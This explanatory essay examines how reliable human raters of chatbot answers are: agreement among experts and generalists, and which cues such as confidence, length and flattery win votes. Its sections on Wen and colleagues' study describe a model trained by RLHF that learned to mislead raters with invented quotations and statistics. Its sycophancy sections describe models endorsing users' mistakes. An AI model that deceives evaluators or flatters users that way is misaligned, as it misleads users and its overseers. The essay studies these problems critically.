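Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten crowd workers whether comments were anti-immigrant. Agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175) because the workers drew the line between criticising immigration policy and attacking immigrants in different places. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In the next pilot, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49. The higher agreement can't be attributed to the wording alone, because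 the researchers had also recruited new workers and dropped two of the eight after a qualifying test.

The two questions give raters most of the definition they need, and someone who reads German can supply the rest. The comments were also short, at around 13 words. The empathy raters scored conversations, some of them several hundred words long, on scales of three, five or seven points. That makes agreement harder, but the experts used the same scales and still reached 0.58. The experts also had a theory of good support that was only implied in the questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd used a more everyday rule and gave credit for good intentions.

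So a generalist can come close to a specialist when the text and the instructions contain everything needed for the judgment. Better instructions would help a little with apixaban. If a company asked whether Answer B tells the user to stop the tablets, any careful reader would get that right. But a generalist wouldn't know whether stopping is necessary for a simple extraction unless the company wrote the answer into the instructions. The company would then need a cardiologist for every prompt, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

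### Trained staff and hired members of the public

Unlike the two studies above, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the most common rating task, choosing between two chatbot answers. Their paper, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, is mainly about a method for coping with flawed reward models. They took 209 prompts in areas such as general knowledge, logical reasoning and mathematics, each with two answers from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan AI. Two groups of people judged whether the first answer was better than, worse than, or as good as the second.

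The paper's main text calls one of these groups "domain experts", but its appendix describes them as highly educated internal annotators with several rounds of annotation training. They were specialists in rating, and nothing in the description suggests that mathematicians rated the mathematics answers. The other group was hired from the general public.

The two groups gave the same judgment 70% of the time. They made opposite choices in only 4.5% of cases, or about nine of the 209 comparisons. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference between the answers and the other called them equal. The 70% is an average across all subjects, so agreement could be good on general knowledge and poor on mathematics. On specialist prompts, agreement may also be weak evidence of accuracy, because both groups could make the same mistake.

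Yan and colleagues also report that AI raters, mainly GPT-4, agreed with the internal annotators 64% of the time. This figure comes from only 85 cases, which the team chose with a focus on those where the two human groups disagreed. On these harder cases, the AI agreed with the public only 44% of the time. The main text presents the 64% beside the public's 70%, which makes the AI raters look slightly worse than the public. Because the two figures come from different kinds of cases, the comparison is very weak evidence about which rater is better.

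### Doctors, patients and the public

Medical studies come closer to the apixaban question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had each answered 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Raters didn't know which chatbot had written which answer.

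The physicians rated ChatGPT highest of the three chatbots for accuracy, completeness and advice on how urgently to seek care, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be the ones that laypeople found harder to understand. A company that relied on lay ratings of clarity could therefore push its model away from the answers that physicians prefer.

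But physicians rated the answers' medical qualities, while laypeople rated whether the answers were easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on. The three chatbots may really have been equally readable. The answers were also good on the whole, and physicians flagged invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings of each chatbot. If most answers deserved a favourable rating, the laypeople were right to give one, and we can't tell from the study whether they would have noticed a dangerous answer. The physicians' expertise was also limited, because most were residents still in specialist training, and their fields included dermatology and radiology, where a specialist is a generalist on many of the questions people post online.

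Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of answers. The two panels mostly used different questions or scales, but both rated empathy from one to five.

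| Answers rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy | By oncologists | By patients |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms and test results: doctors' answers | 6% | 62% |
| Explaining symptoms and test results: GPT-4's answers | 76% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions: doctors' answers | 30% | 70% |
| Treatment decisions: GPT-4's answers | 47% | 17% |

The oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than their colleagues in both kinds of consultation. The patients preferred the doctors in both, by a very large margin when the subject was treatment. Both judgments seem defensible, since oncologists know what doctors usually write and patients know what it is like to receive it.

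On treatment decisions, the patients also trusted GPT-4's answers far less than the oncologists' accuracy ratings would justify. The oncologists judged 96.9% of GPT-4's answers fully accurate, against 98.0% of the doctors'. The patients considered only 51% of GPT-4's answers at least moderately trustworthy, against 93% of the doctors'. They distrusted 933 of GPT-4's answers, but the oncologists found fault with the accuracy of only 59, so at least 874 of the distrusted answers were fully accurate in the oncologists' view. The patients may have recognised the chatbot's style and rated its answers lower, since the researchers removed only its disclaimers and its suggestions to seek professional advice.

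The crowd in the empathy study was more generous than the experts, while these patients were much harsher on the chatbot than the oncologists. A company therefore can't correct generalists' ratings by always lowering them, and a correction that worked for one project could make the ratings in another worse.

### Where the gap grows

The gap seems to widen when a rating depends on checking facts. The clearest evidence comes from *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), in which three doctors compared answers from a German hospital's drug information service with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The service had received the 70 questions about drugs in 2023, nearly all from doctors. The "beginner" rater had one year of experience and the "advanced" rater had four. The "expert" had 23 years and was a specialist in clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs act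 in people.

| Out of 70 questions | One year | Four years | Specialist, 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the service's answer | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer | 32 | 23 | 39 |
| Found a factual error in the service's answer | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The three doctors agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943), but much less on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486). Some disagreement of this kind would remain among equally senior doctors. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.709 when each of ten physicians was compared with the rest of the panel. But the drop from 0.943 to 0.486 happened with the same three doctors and the same answers. The doctor with four years' experience passed at least 16 of the 39 ChatGPT answers in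 which the specialist saw an error, and someone hired from the general public would probably have passed more.

So a rater can choose the right answer without being able to say what is wrong with the other one. That is fine for a preference rating as long as one answer is much better, as it was here. All three doctors could also identify ChatGPT's answers almost every time, which may have made the choice easier. If two answers are closer in quality, the preference may depend on a single factual error, and then the weaker agreement on errors matters more. The study has only one doctor at each level of experience, though, so personal strictness could explain some of the pattern. The least experienced doctor found more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the one with four years of experience.

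Omissions are especially hard for a generalist to spot. The specialist found errors in 12 of the service's answers, while the other two doctors found four and five. The raters' comments showed that they sometimes counted missing information as an error. Another investigator picked the three most serious mistakes in the service's answers, and all three were omissions. One answer failed to mention that taking aspirin with tinzaparin, an injected blood thinner, increases the risk of bleeding.

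ChatGPT's worst mistakes were false statements. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring patients on apixaban's class of drugs with the INR, a blood test that suits older blood thinners such as warfarin but not these. A generalist could catch the Actrapid mistake in seconds by searching for the name online, but a missing warning leaves them nothing to search for. Every sentence may be true in an answer that never asks about other medicines, but the answer has left out something important if the person having a tooth out also takes aspirin.

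Fluent writing probably also widens the gap between specialist and generalist ratings, because a generalist who can't check the medicine may judge the answer by its prose, as with Answer B. Writing that was clearly bad would make the generalist suspicious.

None of these studies varied how long raters had, so the effect of time pressure has to be inferred. At the pace some of Google's contractors described, a cardiologist could probably still reject Answer B from memory, but a generalist would have no time to look anything up. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the service's staff typically needed 30 to 120 minutes to write an answer. With only a few minutes to rate answers to such hard questions, the specialist might have to guess too, and the gap between specialist and generalist might shrink only because the specialist's ratings got worse.

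## How far do specialists agree with one another?

Most comparisons between specialists and generalists treat the specialist's rating as the right one, which makes sense only if other specialists would give the same rating. Agreement among specialists sets a rough ceiling on how well anyone else can match them. If two physicians choose the same answer in 60% of comparisons, a generalist who matches one of them in 55% is close to that ceiling. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the crowd's kappa with communications experts was 0.33, which looks less poor when compared with the 0.58 that the experts reached with one another than with a perfect 1.

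### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Agreement among specialists can be very low. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked psychiatrists to rate chatbot answers about mental health. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

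Three certified psychiatrists, with four, eight and 13 years of clinical experience, spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. Working alone, each then rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a rubric that described each score in words.

The researchers measured reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or from error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

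| Quality rated (5 is always best) | ICC | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
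| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight values show poor agreement. On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable, but the ICC for the averages was still only 0.53 across all ratings.

The psychiatrists' scores were closer together than these coefficients suggest. On average, a rating deviated by about half a point on the five-point scale. Most answers also scored well on harm, and when nearly every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, raters have little real difference to detect. The ICC and kappa can then be very low even if the raters seldom differ by more than a point.

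Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, marginally higher for those that risked reinforcing hallucinations (also 0.60 when rounded), and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points.

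### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A said they always asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass answers that avoided active harm. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe answer as a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Rater C put cultural context first, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another.

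Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement reflects three coherent, legitimate clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. They doubt that more training or discussion would remove it, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible view, and long discussion might produce conformity instead of judgment. They recommend that projects ask specialists to state their approach before they start, and keep the ratings separate instead of averaging them.

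Boundaries are their best example of disagreement. C scored 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored a 4. C wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This is a difference of principle that more clinical knowledge would not settle.

But the wording of the scale probably widened the gap. A 2 meant an answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant it stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care where warranted. An answer that never mentions being an AI but sensibly sends the user to a doctor fits neither description, so C based the score on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. If the researchers had asked about disclaimers and overstepping separately, as Hakimi and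 colleagues did when they split their question about hostile comments, A and C might well have recorded the same facts. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the company can set that policy itself.

The account of C's philosophy is also inconsistent with the harm scores. The researchers say C saw more potential harm in the answers than the others did, and cite C's high scores for harm. But a 5 on their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw less harm than A or B. A psychiatrist can consistently find answers safe but unempathetic, but that wouldn't make C the most worried of the three.

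Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from differing philosophies and how much from each rater's own inconsistency. The steady gaps between the raters' averages do show that a good part of it was systematic. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and call for other panels to repeat the test.

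Psychiatry may also be an unusually hard case. The researchers note that in field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians had met the patients, while the raters had only one message and one answer to go on. B remarked, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

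### Questions of value and questions with firmer answers

Physicians can disagree even about which values are at stake in a decision. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and labelled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or was neutral toward four values: patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice. Physicians then edited 48% of the final 50 cases and revised the labels in 36%.

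To check these labels, eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, with two or three physicians on each case. Two physicians gave the same label 59.0% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527. In 83% of their disagreements, one physician thought a recommendation affected a value and the other thought it didn't. One physician said "promotes" and the other "violates" in only about 7% of all comparisons, so they mostly agreed on the direction of an effect when they both saw one.

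A separate panel of 25 physicians chose between the recommendations themselves, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.244. If the two options were about equally popular overall, two physicians would have agreed on roughly 62% of cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. These results are weak evidence about medical advice in general, because Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose cases that guidelines don't settle. Physicians reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60.

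Agreement is much higher when physicians have specific criteria to check against. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, describes a test set of 795 medical prompts, each with two answers and a rubric written for that prompt. Licensed physicians checked the answers against each rubric item and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88. A third, senior physician settled disputes, so if the company calculated the kappa after that step, the figure overstates how often two physicians agree on their own. The company also has an interest in presenting its data as reliable. Still, 0.88 is far above 0.244, and the difference makes sense. A physician can answer "Does the answer warn about bleeding?" by reading the text, but can't decide that way whether to hold a patient against their will.

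Specialists would mostly agree on the apixaban question. Two cardiologists might disagree about whether a chatbot should answer it at all, or whether Answer A should have asked about other medicines, but both would reject three days without tablets and a course of heparin injections for a simple tooth extraction.

### Sorting the causes of disagreement

When two specialists disagree, a company needs to know why, because different causes call for different remedies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two sets of human preference ratings and gives the most detailed classification of the causes.

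MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair. Its raters were 189 English speakers recruited through Prolific. MultiPref judged their expertise by their education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree, but a degree isn't necessarily in the field of the prompt. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Scale AI recruited its raters, who were roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States.

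Zhang and colleagues called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better, but didn't count pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref's raters compared the answers directly and HelpSteer2's scored each one from 1 to 5. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, which made its raters look more consistent than they were.

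The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
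| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. This is convincing for everyday prompts, because a rater who wants a shorter answer about necklaces isn't making a mistake, but it is less convincing for specialist prompts. Three of the researchers tested the categories on 50 new pairs from each set and reached a kappa of just under 0.6, so the sorting was partly a matter of judgment. They were also AI researchers, and a reader who didn't know the medicine might misclassify some pairs. If one rater preferred the shorter apixaban answer because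 it was right and another preferred the longer one because it looked thorough, such a reader might put the pair under "length".

Specialists disagree for many of the same reasons as everyone else. Some disagreements come from errors, as when a tired physician overlooks a sentence, and a second look usually resolves them. Others come from details missing from the prompt. The user with the apixaban question doesn't say whether the tooth will come out easily or need surgery, so two cardiologists who assume different operations may give different ratings without disagreeing about any medical fact. More detail in the prompt would bring their ratings closer.

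Specialists from different schools of practice will still disagree after a second look, as when A emphasizes avoiding harm and B emphasizes keeping the user talking. Evidence about patients could in principle show which approach works better. Until then, a company can record which school each rater belongs to. Disagreements about values, such as how far to override a patient's wishes for the patient's own good, would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

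Specialists also work outside their own subfields. ProMedical's test set covers 26 specialties, but its panel had only 10 physicians. Unless some of them had more than one specialty, at least 16 of the 26 had no specialist on the panel. Their high agreement may therefore be due in large part to the rubrics, which listed what a surgeon should look for in an answer about genetics. Without a rubric, a physician in that position is closer to a generalist, and the prompt is better sent to someone else.

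Finally, specialists may disagree because two answers are about equally good. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement between raters as a sign of how strongly people prefer one answer, but they warn that the signal is noisy. If five cardiologists split three to two, they may hold opposed views, or they may all think it hardly matters which answer the user gets.

### The price of a second opinion

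Telling these causes apart usually requires at least two specialists per prompt, and often a conversation with them. ProMedical, for example, used ten physicians with at least five years of clinical practice each. They worked independently, and the senior physician stepped in only for disputes. One comparison, consisting of a prompt, two answers and the rubric checks, took about 30 minutes on average.

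The company paid $4 per comparison, which Geng and colleagues describe as well above the market rate for labelling text. At 30 minutes per comparison, that is $8 an hour, far below the $105 an hour that Mercor gives as its average or the $250 that Multimodal RewardBench paid its experts.

Having two physicians judge each comparison in the 795-prompt test set would cost about $6,400 at ProMedical's rate, or about $199,000 at $250 an hour, before any disputes. Time is just as much of an obstacle. ProMedical's training set has about 50,000 examples, and two physicians spending half an hour on each would need 50,000 hours, or about two and a half years for ten physicians working full-time. ProMedical instead had language models write the rubrics and label the answers, while medical professionals checked batches of the rubrics.

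Many projects save money by using one specialist per prompt, as UltraMedical's developers did for their 1,000 reviewed pairs. These projects can't measure how far specialists agree. If the one specialist is as strict as rater C, the ratings will look consistent, and nobody will know that another psychiatrist would have scored most of the answers two points higher on boundaries.

### Does low agreement make expertise unnecessary?

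Even three trained psychiatrists may not agree about an answer, and on some questions a company may gain little by paying for a psychiatrist. For example, whether a chatbot must always remind users that it is an AI is partly a matter for the public, and C's medical training doesn't entitle C to decide it alone.

For questions that have a right answer, though, the argument confuses agreement with accuracy. The physicians who agree on 60% of cases show the difference. Suppose each comparison has one correct choice, and each physician is right with probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

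$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.60$$

This gives a *p* of about 0.72, taking the solution where physicians do better than chance. A generalist who is right with probability *q* and agrees with one of these physicians 55% of the time must satisfy

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.55$$

and *q* comes out at about 0.61. A gap of five points in agreement therefore hides a gap of 11 points in accuracy. In 1,000 comparisons the physician would make about 280 mistakes and the generalist about 390. The 55% looked close to the ceiling only because the floor was close too, since two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time.

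The calculation depends on the raters making their mistakes independently, and generalists often won't. If nine in ten generalists wrongly prefer Answer B because of its neat timetable, any two of them will agree 82% of the time. That is well above the physicians' 60%, so a company that chose its raters by agreement alone would hire the generalists.

The studies in which specialists disagreed also provide no evidence that generalists would do as well. Jafari and colleagues had only psychiatrists rate the answers. Chandak and colleagues gave their panel two recommendations that physicians had already judged medically reasonable, so much of the expert judgment came before the panel voted. A generalist given a free choice might prefer a third option that all 25 physicians would have rejected.

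High agreement among specialists doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Even if all three psychiatrists had given the same score to an answer to a suicidal user, the score would have been a prediction about what that person would do next, and checking it would require following real users over time. For apixaban, researchers have followed patients who stopped or continued their tablets before procedures, so a cardiologist who prefers Answer A can cite that evidence as well as colleagues who agree.

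## What do raters reward when they cannot check an answer?

A generalist may have to choose between two medical answers without the evidence or colleagues a cardiologist could consult. The generalist can still see how long each answer is, how confident it sounds, how neatly it is formatted, how well it reads and whether it agrees with the user. If raters choose by these features, the company ends up with a record of which answers look right, whether or not they are correct.

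### Two answers about a painkiller

Suppose the apixaban user has had the tooth out and writes, "I assume ibuprofen is fine for the pain?" The company again gets two answers from the model. Answer C is short: "Ibuprofen is probably best avoided, because with apixaban it can make bleeding more likely. Paracetamol usually suits people on blood thinners better, but please check with a pharmacist." Answer D opens with "Yes, ibuprofen is safe to take." It continues for three sections with headings, which include a dosing schedule and an argument that the two drugs don't interact because ibuprofen acts on inflammation and apixaban on clotting.

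Answer D is wrong, although it is correct that the two drugs work differently. Apixaban slows clotting, while ibuprofen makes platelets, the blood cells that first plug a wound, less sticky. Because the drugs work differently, their effects on bleeding add up. Ibuprofen can also damage the stomach lining.

| What a generalist sees | Answer C | Answer D | What a pharmacist would check |
|---|---|---|---|
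| Confidence | "Probably", "usually" | "Yes" | Whether the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding (they do) |
| Length and layout | Two sentences | Three headings and a schedule | Whether any dose is wise for someone on apixaban |
| Explanation | One brief reason | A fluent account of both drugs | Whether different mechanisms rule out an interaction (they don't) |
| Agreement | Contradicts the user | Confirms the user's assumption | The user's kidneys, past ulcers and other medicines |

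It is reasonable for generalists to judge an answer by the features they can see, because people who know a subject can usually write about it at more length, with more detail and less hesitation, than people who don't. But a chatbot can write fluently and in detail whether or not it is right, so a rater can infer much less from these features in a chatbot's answer than in a person's.

The cues are also the same for everyone, so raters who rely on them tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of raters know about the interaction or look it up, and choose C. The other 70% go by appearance, and four in five of them choose D. C then gets 44% of the votes. If the uninformed 70% had guessed at random instead, C would have got 65%, and a majority vote among many raters would almost always have picked the right answer.

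### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some outputs came from models with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, and others from models instructed to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific then marked each output for several kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

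The researchers also annotated 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. They call these annotations "expert", meaning that they did the work carefully, not that they are specialists in the subjects. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Tone of the output | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
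| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd missed errors in every group, but the gap was about 5 points for cautious outputs and 22 for assertive ones. The crowd was also most suspicious of the cautious outputs, in which the researchers found the fewest errors. The researchers think these outputs had fewer errors because they were shorter and contained fewer claims. Both problems would hurt Answer C, since raters would be more likely to doubt its "probably" than Answer D's "yes".

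The researchers' own figures are less reliable than the crowd's, partly because the researchers knew what they were testing. Their sample was also small. It had 300 outputs, about 60 in each of five styles, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs. Complex language had much less effect than confidence. The crowd found factual errors in 5.1% of the outputs written in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language.

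Confident outputs also got better overall scores from a separate group of raters. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers tend to sound assured. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, expert annotators and language models compare answers, and similarly found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

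These results come from 2023 and involve models much weaker than current ones. The prompts were mostly everyday ones, and many of the facts could be checked with an online search. A generalist would probably do worse on a question about a drug interaction, which takes more than finding the right page.

Raters don't always overlook errors, though. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes an evaluation in which people rated health chatbots through small tasks on Karya, an annotation platform. These raters strongly penalised missing information and factual errors, even subtle ones, that two AI judges tended to overlook. This result only compares people with AI judges, so the raters may still have missed much of what a doctor would have caught.

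### Persuasive errors and too little time

Raters may also judge an answer by how it looks because they have no time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained to score well with a stand-in for human raters.

In the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Each task used 250 questions, and participants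 earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, a reward model built from public votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

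The public votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the share of outputs that were correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance.

The trained model's wrong answers looked better. Before training, its arguments sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers could easily spot. After training, the arguments were consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that readers found convincing. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" supported it.

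The programmers could test the code, so they didn't have to judge it by appearance alone. But in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. Their verdicts correlated better with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). These students had relevant training, unlike a generalist rating a medical prompt, but they still approved programs that handled the easy cases because those were the cases they had time to check.

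Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of this result, and they give the details in a longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. During training on the reading task, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information to answer. The reward model received no passage, and could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages in one of the three setups, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, but accuracy fell considerably when they removed the full passages.

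Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Many rating jobs fit that description, but this explanation isn't in the original paper, which presents the training as standard. The size of the effect under ordinary training is therefore unknown.

The critique has less bearing on what raters reward. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't change its result that people given three minutes accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Because of the bugs, the reward model had to score arguments without access to the facts, roughly as a generalist does on a specialist prompt.

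### Agreement with the user

A generalist can also see whether an answer agrees with the user, and Answer D confirms what the user already assumed. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that raters encourage sycophancy.

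"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic collected from crowd workers in 2022. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so the raters' preference for agreement was mild.

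Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose the agreeing answer were persuaded by the writing rather than by flattery, as a generalist might be by Answer D. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 agreeing answers for each misconception and using a reward model to pick the best.

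Newer work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. They did this for Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries.

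| What the user claimed | Anthropic crowd workers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| A valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| A contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| An invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data comes from cases where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate. The worst figure, +23.4, comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own messages. Anthropic's crowd workers, who were paid to judge as if they had written the requests, scored only +3.4 on the same kind of claim. A paid rater may have less reason than a user to want the user to be right.

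The comparison relies on an AI model to judge both whether each claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. The model matched people's labels on about 92% of test items, but it could be wrong about specialist claims. An agreeable answer may also win because it is clearer or longer, and these gaps don't separate those effects from agreeableness. The main breakdown doesn't have a category for false factual claims, such as the user's assumption about ibuprofen.

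*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and language models judged answers that the researchers had altered to add one feature. People chose the sycophantic versions about 50% of the time, while the language models chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. On average, then, people neither favoured nor rejected sycophancy. If the same rate held for the ibuprofen question, the dangerous, sycophantic answer would still get half the votes.

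### Length and layout

People also like longer answers, but in Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length only until the answers began to repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree and found that length was the most common cause in both datasets, evidently because some raters want longer answers than others do. Where raters are split like this, length adds disagreement to the ratings more than it pushes them in one direction. The split may be less even on specialist prompts, because raters can mistake extra detail for extra knowledge, but none of these studies analyzed specialist prompts separately.

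Evidence that people favour headings and bullet points for their own sake is thin. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. They chose the formatted version in about 34 of their 60 verdicts (57%), which could easily be chance. Four of five AI judges chose the formatted version almost every time.

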